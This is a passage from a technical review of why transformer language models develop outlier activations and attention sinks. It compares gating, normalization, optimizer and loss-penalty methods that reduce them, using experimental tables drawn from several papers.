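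Large values probably do more than rescale. In LLaMA-2, the massive activations also give the first token a nearly constant key, which attracts attention, and a gain close to zero would erase that key. Su and colleagues' test with a fixed divisor also showed harm that rescaling can't explain. The hypothesis therefore describes outlier dimensions better than it describes massive activations, which seem to act on softmax by creating the attention sink. Capping the residual stream removes both, so the clipping runs can't show which removal makes training diverge. The gated model's success suggests that it is the loss of the sink, because the gate replaces the sink's function in attention and leaves RMSNorm unchanged.

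### Replacing normalization with a pointwise function

If outliers exist to change a shared divisor, they should disappear when there is no divisor to change. Qiu and colleagues tested this with Dynamic Tanh, a substitute for normalization layers from *Transformers without Normalization* (2025):

$$\text{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i$$

The learned number $\alpha$ is the same for all coordinates, while $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the gain and offset for coordinate $i$. Tanh still squashes extreme values, because its output stays between −1 and 1. But the function acts on each coordinate separately, so a large value in one doesn't affect the others.

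The outliers disappeared, but training became less stable. The ordinary model used a learning rate of 0.0043, while the Dynamic Tanh model worked best at 0.002 and trained stably at the higher rate only with gated attention. Also adding a gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer narrowed the gap in loss to the RMSNorm model from 0.084 to 0.018. A gap of 0.084 means almost 9% higher perplexity, which is much worse than the effect of the cap of 1,000.

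Other groups got much better results without normalization. *Transformers without Normalization* reports that LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, reached a loss within 0.01 of the RMSNorm versions. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh to a perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 for ordinary pre-norm. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153. They conclude that a model can perform just as well without massive activations.

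Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. The LLaMA models needed an extra learned scale after the embeddings and carefully chosen starting values for $\alpha$, smaller for larger models. Owen and colleagues used the same embedding scale in their one-billion-parameter model and found that most of the initial weight scales they tried gave drastically worse results. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026), which proposes a more stable replacement, also describes Dynamic Tanh as fragile in deep networks.

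The learning rate may matter as well. Sun and colleagues trained a larger model at a rate of 0.0003, less than a tenth of the rate in the Qwen team's runs. The difference in model size means the rates aren't directly comparable, but in vision models Dynamic Tanh also became unstable when the learning rate was high relative to the starting value of $\alpha$. Outliers may therefore be one way to keep training stable at high learning rates, and may be unnecessary at lower ones.

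Dynamic Tanh also does not remove all rescaling, because softmax still has a shared denominator. Sun and colleagues' model therefore kept rescaling in attention, where it may be most needed. The measured share of attention sinks in their model rose from 46% to 61%.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) removes the normalization layers, weakens what each block adds to the residual stream, and normalizes the queries and keys to keep attention from collapsing onto too few tokens. The resulting model had far fewer outliers and learned as fast as an ordinary pre-norm model at sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters. Training became unstable without any mechanism to regulate attention.

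### Limiting the feed-forward network

Qiu and colleagues also limited outliers indirectly, by replacing SiLU in the feed-forward network with a sigmoid. A sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so the product of the two expanded vectors can't grow as fast. The largest activation at the end of training was 1,300 with the sigmoid, compared with 6,000 with SiLU. The peaks during training were about 10,000 with the sigmoid and more than 40,000 with SiLU.

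The sigmoid version ended with a loss 0.011 higher. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the model's reduced ability to rescale. But the cap of 1,000 was stricter and raised the loss by only 0.006, so smaller outliers probably don't account for the whole 0.011. Earlier work had already found that sigmoid gates do worse than SiLU in this position.

Their better evidence comes from repeating the comparison in models that can also rescale through the gated normalization described below. There the sigmoid version was slightly better than the SiLU version, by 0.002 to 0.003. If the sigmoid were simply a worse function, it should still have done worse with the extra gate.

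### Two substitutes for outliers

If the hypothesis is correct, a model will stop producing outliers once it can rescale its vectors without them. The team designed two other ways to do this rescaling.

The first moves the outlier from the activations into the weights. A learned vector $\lambda$ multiplies the coordinates before RMSNorm:

$$y=\text{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x)$$

This differs from the ordinary gain, which acts after the division and can't affect the divisor. In one trained model, $\lambda$ reached 7.19 at coordinate 1326, where the ordinary gain was only 0.06. An activation there counts about 52 times as much in the sum of squares as it would without $\lambda$, but the two factors together scale its own contribution by only 0.43. A moderate value in the residual stream can therefore raise the divisor as much as an outlier would without $\lambda$.

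In a 2-billion-parameter model, the learned vector reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss by 0.003. In the 24-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no coordinate stood out persistently any more. Outliers still surged during the first tenth of training and then quickly shrank. The team suggests that the model relies on activations until $\lambda$ has grown large enough to take over.

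The second substitute, gated normalization, computes a factor for each coordinate from the normalized vector itself:

$$y=\text{RMSNorm}(x),\qquad g=\sigma\big(B\,\text{SiLU}(Ay)\big),\qquad y'=g\odot y$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $A$ is a matrix that shrinks the vector to a few numbers, such as 16, and $B$ expands it again. The gates add 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, or about 0.2% (the paper says 2%, apparently in error), and increase its running time by about 5%. With the gates, the early surge of outliers did not occur. The ordinary gains also stayed much closer to 1 (the most extreme was 0.73), so the model no longer suppressed any coordinate after normalization.

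The team trained mixture-of-experts models of two sizes with each substitute, using 1.2 trillion tokens for the smaller size and 500 billion for the larger. All the models also had gated attention. The scores are averages over eleven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability. In the 4-bit version, both weights and activations have 4 bits.

| | 7B, 16 bits | 24B, 16 bits | 24B, 4 bits | Points lost at 4 bits |
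|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 41.73 | 52.71 | 50.89 | 1.82 |
| With the learned vector | 42.85 | 52.99 | 49.84 | 3.15 |
| With gated normalization | 43.11 | 54.79 | 53.43 | 1.36 |

The model with gated normalization scores highest throughout, and its 4-bit version scores higher than the 16-bit model without it. At 24 billion parameters, gated normalization adds 2 points, nearly 40% of which comes from one mathematics test, where the score rose from 53.92 to 62.70. Applying SmoothQuant, which shifts large values from activations into weights before quantization, changes the 4-bit scores by only 0.1 to 0.4 points and does not change the ranking.

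The learned vector halves the largest value in the residual stream but makes 4-bit quantization worse. The size of outliers in the stream is therefore a poor guide to how well a pre-norm model will quantize. The quantizer rounds the inputs to the weight matrices. Most of these inputs are normalized copies of the stream, and the learned vector still creates large values inside the normalization layer.

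A variant of the gate with one factor per token, instead of one per coordinate, is better evidence about the hypothesis than the higher scores are. It can only make the whole vector larger or smaller, which is what Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers do. This variant reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as the separate gates did, and the model performed about as well as the baseline, as expected if the outliers served mainly to rescale. The additional gains from separate gates come from scaling each coordinate individually, which an outlier can't do, so they aren't evidence about what outliers do.

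The gate's activation function also mattered. Replacing the sigmoid with tanh, SiLU or no function led to unstable outliers with the separate gates and made training diverge with the single gate.

### Other reasons why capped training might diverge

In the conference talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu concludes from the clipping results that rescaling is crucial for stable training. The paper itself leaves open why a network would need rescaling to learn, and at least three other explanations for the divergence remain possible.

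A clipped value passes back no gradient. The derivative of clipping at a threshold $c$ is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\text{clip}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x|<c\\ 0 & \text{if } |x|>c\end{cases}$$

Suppose a block pushes a coordinate to 150 and the cap is 100. A small change to that block's weights doesn't change the clipped value, so the loss provides no gradient for moving the 150 up or down. Because the cap is on the residual stream, every earlier block also gets no gradient through this coordinate for this token.

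Training can succeed even when clipping blocks some gradients. *Transformers without Normalization* includes image classifiers in which clipping replaces normalization. The clipping function, hardtanh, limits $\alpha x$ to between −1 and 1. Since $\alpha$ is learned, so is the threshold on $x$, which is $1/\alpha$. The base-size model reached 82.2% accuracy with hardtanh, 82.5% with tanh and 82.3% with LayerNorm. Without a squashing function, training diverged. However, these models clip only the copy of the vector that enters each block, so gradients still pass freely along the residual stream.

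The gated language model still trained with a cap of 10, which is further evidence against this explanation. Models with gated attention tend to keep an outlier dimension that is large on most tokens, so the cap probably blocked that dimension's gradient nearly everywhere. But the ordinary model's values are larger and may have lost more of their gradients. A run that clips values in the forward pass but passes gradients back as if nothing had been clipped would settle the question.

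Capping activations may also let larger gradients through, because *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* argues that massive activations weaken the gradients that sinks concentrate. In the models tested, the gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Under the paper's bound for RMSNorm, capping a single outlier of 6,000 at 100 allows gradients up to 55 times larger if the ordinary coordinates stay the same size.

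The paper tested this idea in a 300-million-parameter model by weakening the gradients that flow back through short value vectors, such as the sink's, while leaving the forward calculation unchanged. Massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks largely remained. The rescaling hypothesis gives no reason to expect this result, because it concerns the forward calculation.

Both hypotheses predict the results in the clipping table. Gated attention gives the model another way to rescale, but it also removes most of the sink and therefore the concentrated gradients. Capping the residual stream of a model with ordinary attention and weakened sink gradients would help distinguish the hypotheses. If that model trained successfully with a cap of 100, the gradients would be the better explanation.

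The third possibility is that the learning rate was too high for a capped model. Dynamic Tanh needed a lower rate than RMSNorm, and capped models might need one too.

Where the clipping happens also matters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the Qwen team tried to stabilize training by clipping the output of each attention and feed-forward block at 300 or 100 before adding it to the residual stream. They used a learning rate of 0.008, at which the ordinary model had trouble converging. Neither cap solved the problem, but normalizing the blocks' outputs did. The team concluded that large activations in the residual stream are not the only source of instability. This kind of cap limits only what each block adds, so the total in the residual stream can still grow from block to block.

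DeepSeek reportedly clips successfully one step earlier, inside the feed-forward network. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (jianyuh, 2026), an outside account of how the company trained DeepSeek-V4, describes a clamp on the SwiGLU activations. The clamp is one of two measures against loss spikes, which DeepSeek had traced to outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. It limits the values that tend to become massive activations while letting gradients flow unhindered along the residual stream.

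## Models trained to have few or no outliers

When Qiu and colleagues clipped activations during training, an ordinary model diverged with a cap of 100, while a model with gated attention could train with a cap of 10. Other researchers didn't clip activations. They changed the attention formula, the optimizer or the training loss to make outliers less likely, then measured peak activations and performance. Several of these models kept peak activations below 50 and performed as well as ordinary models or better. Standard training therefore seems to produce outliers that language modeling doesn't require, at least at the sizes tested.

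### Heads that learn to do nothing

For *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko and colleagues looked at where BERT's outliers sit. In layers 10 and 11, more than 97% of the outliers in the feed-forward output were on separators, full stops and commas. Some attention heads put almost all their attention on these tokens, whose value vectors are close to zero, so the heads add almost nothing to the residual stream. In a vision transformer, uninformative patches such as pieces of background played the same part. The team explains the outliers in four steps:

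1. A head that should leave a token unchanged puts its attention on tokens with little content and learns to give them tiny value vectors.
2. All other tokens must then get weights near zero, which requires a wide gap between the scores that enter the softmax.
3. Normalization shrinks large values before they reach the attention block, so the previous feed-forward network must produce very large ones to create that gap.
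4. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the gap wider.

To illustrate the second step, suppose an attention head attends over one separator and 127 other tokens that all have the same score. To keep the others' combined weight below 1%, the separator's score must be 9.4 higher than theirs, and to keep it below 0.1%, 11.8 higher. Each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 to the required gap, which has no upper limit.

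### Clipped softmax and gated attention

If this account is right, a head that can output zero directly should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways of allowing it. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and then clips them:

$$\text{clip}\big((1+a)\,\text{softmax}(x)-a;\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $a=0.03$, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. In a text of 128 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of about 0.008, so its output is zero. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which removes the pressure in step 4.

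The other way is gated attention, in which a small learned layer computes each head's gate from the token's own vector:

$$\text{sigmoid}(G(x))\odot\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V$$

The team trained BERT-base, a 125-million-parameter version of OPT and a small vision transformer (ViT) from scratch. The table shows perplexity for the language models and ImageNet accuracy for ViT. The peak is the largest value in the attention layers' output, averaged over the test data.

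| Model | Attention | Full precision | Peak | Weights and activations at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| ViT | Ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
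| ViT | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| ViT | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

Clipped softmax lowers BERT's peak activation by 97% and slightly improves its perplexity. In a control that stretched the attention weights only upward, so that they could reach exactly 1 but not exactly 0, the peak stayed at 741. This supports the explanation that the reduction depends on exact zeros.

Clipped softmax made OPT worse at both full precision and 8 bits, and the researchers had no explanation. The cause may be that OPT is a decoder, in which early tokens attend to only a few others and late tokens attend to hundreds, so a fixed cutoff affects them very differently. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) presents a revised version that works for decoders.

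Gating reduced outliers in all three models, but it was less effective in larger versions of OPT. At 1.3 billion parameters, it cut the peak activation from 428 to 67 and barely changed perplexity, which was 12.13 without gating and 12.21 with it. When the models were quantized to 8 bits, perplexity still rose to 29.95 with gating, compared with 990 without it.

Later results at larger scale are better. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* quotes the Qwen team's figures for a 15-billion-parameter model, in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average peak activation from about 1,053 to about 94. In the paper's own million-parameter models, gating cut the peak from 75 to 36, but its effect on the sink was too small to distinguish from chance. The gates in these small models were 69% open on average,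 compared with 12% in the Qwen model. A model evidently has to learn to close its gates before it can stop relying on a sink, and 1,500 training steps were too few for the small models to learn this.

### A sink that is not a token

A model can also keep its sink but move it out of the text. The simplest way is to add a constant to the softmax denominator:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

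The weights now add up to less than 1, as if the rest went to an extra token with score $b$ and a value vector of zero. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models learn a sink of this kind. Qiu and colleagues found that real tokens in GPT-OSS do not act as sinks and have no massive activations. However, GPT-OSS still has some outlier dimensions, as does Qwen3-Next, the gated model whose largest activation is 38.5.

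The small model with learned biases that Sun, Chen and colleagues trained, mentioned earlier, was a GPT-2 with a more flexible version of this sink. Each head had a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

The extra key replaces the sink token's nearly constant key, and the extra value replaces the constant vector that LLaMA-2 adds through its first token. These biases removed GPT-2's massive activations, but Owen and colleagues got mixed results with them in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA, so the method may not work in every architecture.

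Another option is to drop the softmax. Qiu and colleagues replaced it with linear attention in a 2-billion-parameter model. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 510 and the loss from 1.964 to 1.933. Massive activations disappeared, but outlier dimensions again remained. We can't attribute the lower loss to smaller outliers, because linear attention changes much else about how a model processes text.

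In all these cases, changing attention removes the massive activations, but outlier dimensions remain. This suggests the two have at least partly different causes.

### Separating attention sinks from massive activations

Removing the massive activations in LLaMA-3 also removes its attention sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues argue that the link between the two comes from pre-norm design and is not inevitable. They base this on the 7-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier, which they trained on 100 billion tokens, changing one choice at a time.

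| Change | Perplexity | Share of sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
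| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One attention gate per token, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned gate for each channel that ignores the input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate computed from the token's embedding alone | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Massive activations and attention sinks can be reduced separately. Changing the normalization nearly eliminates massive activations but leaves the sinks almost as common as before, and excluding early positions from the loss does the reverse. Perplexity barely changes in either case, so this model needs neither phenomenon to predict text well.

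A gate removes attention sinks only if it responds to the token's current vector and acts on heads or channels separately. A fixed gate changes little, which fits the idea that the sink lets a head adjust how much it contributes at each token. An and colleagues, who compared five attention variants, also found that a gate reduces the sinks. When all heads shared one gate, Sun and colleagues' sink measure was 31.2%, and the Qwen team found that 30.1% of attention still went to the first token. The measures are not identical, but in both experiments the shared gate shrank the activations and left much of the sink in place.

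Replacing SwiGLU with an ordinary GELU network still gave a peak of 3,369 at the same perplexity, so gated feed-forward networks are not necessary for massive activations. A model with no feed-forward networks reached 637, though its perplexity was worse (10.8). Shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 cut the share of sinks to 4.1% and the peak to 291. The team suggests that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. Perplexity also rose to 11.3, so smaller heads are not a practical remedy.

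The training objective can also affect outliers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a small model trained to find a value hidden in a text. When the loss covered every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention and the peak was 75. When the loss covered only the final answer, the figures were 4.9% and 26. Accuracy was similar (32.0% and 33.3%), but picking a value from the text at random would score 25%, so neither model had learned the task well.

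### Adam and the outlier dimensions

The outlier dimensions that survive changes to attention may come from the optimizer. Developers train nearly all language models with Adam or a close relative such as AdamW, which gives every parameter its own step size. This makes the updates depend on the coordinate system. If we rotated the coordinate system of the residual stream, Adam would make different updates, while plain gradient descent (SGD) would make the same updates in rotated form.

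Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, propose an optimizer called OrthoAdam that removes this preference. It multiplies each gradient $g$ by a fixed random rotation $R$, runs Adam on the result, and rotates the update back:

$$\text{update}=R^\top\,\text{Adam}(R\,g)$$

They combined it with softmax-1, which is the formula above with $b=0$. The table shows GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. The peaks are averages over the layers.

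| Attention and optimizer | Perplexity | Peak, first token | Peak, other tokens | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, Adam | 22.9 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 142 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 22.7 | 1,134 | 968 | 144 |
| Ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 4,285 | 433 | 20 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 318 | 262 | 7 |

Softmax-1 shrinks the first token's activation peak to roughly the level of the other tokens' peaks, which it barely changes. OrthoAdam mainly shrinks the peaks of the other tokens. The softmax-1 result matches GPT-OSS, where a learned sink removed the massive activations but not the outlier dimensions.

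The effects of softmax-1 and OrthoAdam are harder to separate in a LLaMA-style model of the same size. OrthoAdam alone had no visible effect there (the peak for tokens after the first was 1,627 with Adam and 1,629 with OrthoAdam), but with softmax-1 it reduced that peak to 157. The combination also worked in a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, where the first token's peak fell from 56,798 to 182 and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity to 3,578 in the ordinary model but only to 13.6 in the modified one.

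Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause of the outliers, but their ablation shows that Adam isn't the only cause. All the models above also use a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for the whole vector. In shorter runs, the full combination gave a peak of 43.5. Restoring one gain per coordinate raised the peak to 737, and restoring the ordinary softmax raised it to 726. Like Adam, separate gains treat each coordinate individually, so it makes sense that changing the optimizer is not enough. Training with SGD and momentum gave an even lower peak of 17.8 and a good perplexity, but it took eight times as many steps and also used softmax-1 and the single gain.

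*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method at larger scale. A 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens with a single-gain RMSNorm, a learned projection after the embeddings, and Muon, an optimizer that does not favor individual coordinates. The excess kurtosis of its activations, which is zero for a normal distribution, was 0.04, compared with 1,819 in standard models. At 4 bits the model averaged 35.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam, and training took 2% longer.

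### Penalizing large activations

A more direct method is to make large activations expensive. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *TWEO*, add a penalty to the training loss and leave the architecture and the optimizer alone:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\text{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{|A^{(l)}|}{\tau}\right)^{4}\right]$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, $N$ is the number of layers, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $\tau$ is normally 3. Unlike clipping, the penalty does not change any value directly and has a gradient everywhere. An activation of 1.5 adds 0.06 to the sum inside the mean, one of 3 adds 1, and one of 30 adds 10,000. A value of 2,622, the largest in LLaMA-2-7B, would add about 580 billion. If that value persisted through the model's middle layers, it would add roughly 300 to a training loss that is normally around 2, even after averaging over a text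 of 4,096 tokens.

| GPT-2 size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, with penalty | Peak, ordinary | Peak, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 20.04 | 18.68 | 823 | 17 |
| 350M | 16.77 | 15.18 | 24,563 | 19 |
| 774M | 14.78 | 13.79 | 32,361 | 18 |

Perplexity fell by 7–9% at all three sizes, and it also fell from 13.84 to 12.77 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The penalty may help as other kinds of regularization do, so the gain doesn't prove that outliers were hurting the ordinary models, but it is strong evidence that these models don't need them. Image classifiers gained less. The accuracy of Swin-S, a vision transformer with 50 million parameters, rose from 82.7% to 82.8% while its peak activation fell from 6,402 to 35.

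The supplement to *TWEO* varies $\tau$, which makes it the nearest thing to a threshold sweep during training.

| $\tau$ | GPT-2 peak | GPT-2 perplexity | Swin-T peak | Swin-T accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 823 | 20.04 | 1,556 | 81.2% |
| 5 | 28 | 18.89 | 34 | 81.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 18.68 | 22 | 81.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 18.68 | 6 | 80.6% |

GPT-2's perplexity does not worsen even when its largest activation throughout training is about 6, the outlier threshold in *LLM.int8()*. Swin-T, a smaller version of Swin-S, loses 0.6 points at that setting. The supplement lists a perplexity of 18.83 elsewhere for the GPT-2 model with $\tau=3$, so differences of 0.2 mean little.

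Small activations also make it possible to train in an 8-bit floating-point format, which takes fewer computing resources but can't represent values above 448. The ordinary 350-million-parameter GPT-2 trained in this format ended with a perplexity of 127, while the model trained with the penalty reached 15.64.

Liang and colleagues conclude that outliers don't depend on the data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average peak was 1,690 on real text and 1,622 on random tokens, while a model with untrained weights never exceeded 10. This shows that the trained weights produce outliers on almost any input. Features of the training text, such as very common tokens, may still have shaped those weights, as Puccetti and colleagues proposed for BERT.

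### Shrinking the strongest directions of a weight matrix

Liang and colleagues attribute large activations to alignment between weight matrices. The first feed-forward matrix stretches its input along certain directions, and if a row of the second matrix points in one of those directions, the product is very large. In one vision transformer, they used only the strongest direction and the GELU function to predict an activation of 884, and the actual value was 880.

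Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, use the same idea to repair models that already have outliers. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of components, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how strongly it stretches its input. Their method, selective spectral decay, penalizes

$$\frac{\lambda}{n+1}\sum_i\sigma_i^{\,n+1}$$

With $n=1$ this is ordinary weight decay. The paper uses $n=2$, which penalizes the largest components more strongly. It applies the penalty only to layers where at most three components account for 95% of the largest activation.

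They fine-tuned SigLIP2, Google's image encoder, on ImageNet for ten epochs with and without the penalty. The largest activation in layer 9 was 1,166 without the penalty and 615 with it. Accuracy in full precision was 85.0% either way, but at 4 bits, with the best quantization method, it was 65.6% without the penalty and 73.0% with it. So a pretrained model's largest activation can be cut by about half without losing full-precision accuracy if the weights have time to adjust, much as BERT learned new tasks with its outlier dimensions switched off. The experiment doesn't show whether the outliers can be removed altogether, or whether the same holds for language models with massive activations.

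Chavan and colleagues also argue that outliers grow with longer pretraining. They base this on SigLIP2, which has larger outliers than its less heavily trained predecessors, but those models also differ in their data and training methods. More training doesn't always produce larger outliers. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848, even as the share of sinks rose to 63.3%. Switching off weight decay had a far larger effect, raising the largest activation to 12,275.

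### A separate stream for the answer

Some researchers think massive activations serve a purpose that the model can't easily work without. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tests one version of this view. In a standard transformer, the residual stream holds both intermediate results and the final result that the model turns into its output. If massive activations exist only because these two roles conflict, separating the roles should make the outliers disappear.

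The test splits the stream in two. Each block writes to a scratch stream and can erase from it. The second stream only accumulates results, and by the end of training the model predicts the next token from this stream alone. The table compares the stream that each 290-million-parameter model uses to predict the next token. Size is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by the average magnitude of the median coordinate. Concentration is the main outlier's magnitude on the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

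| Model | Size | Concentration on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Split stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Split stream, with a stronger penalty on writing to the answer stream | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The answer stream developed an outlier in the same coordinate as the scratch stream. Forcing the model to write there less often concentrated the outlier further on the first token. According to the paper, this suggests that the feature has a function and that the model rebuilds the feature wherever the model reads its answer.

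The result is good evidence against the idea of conflicting roles, but much weaker evidence that models need massive activations. The split model still used ordinary softmax attention, so a sink would still have been useful to its heads. Its outlier was only seven times the median, far too small for a massive activation. The standard model's main outlier wasn't a typical massive activation either, because it was no larger on the first token than elsewhere. The model with normalized queries and keys reached about the same perplexity with no large outlier and no concentration on the first token. Each version was trained only once.

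### Tasks that may need a sink

The stronger arguments for necessity concern attention sinks. One, mentioned earlier, is that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and that this mixing could make the tokens' vectors too similar over many layers. A gate can also limit mixing, which may be why the gated models above lose their sinks without losing accuracy.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* also cites a proof that transformers with softmax attention need sinks for "trigger-conditional" tasks, in which a model must respond to a particular signal and otherwise do nothing. The proof supports the account of heads that do nothing, and it is compatible with GPT-OSS and the gated models, which have another way to produce an output near zero. It does not imply that a sink needs massive activations, since the 7-billion-parameter model with a peak of 92 had nearly as many sinks as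 the one with a peak of 3,818.
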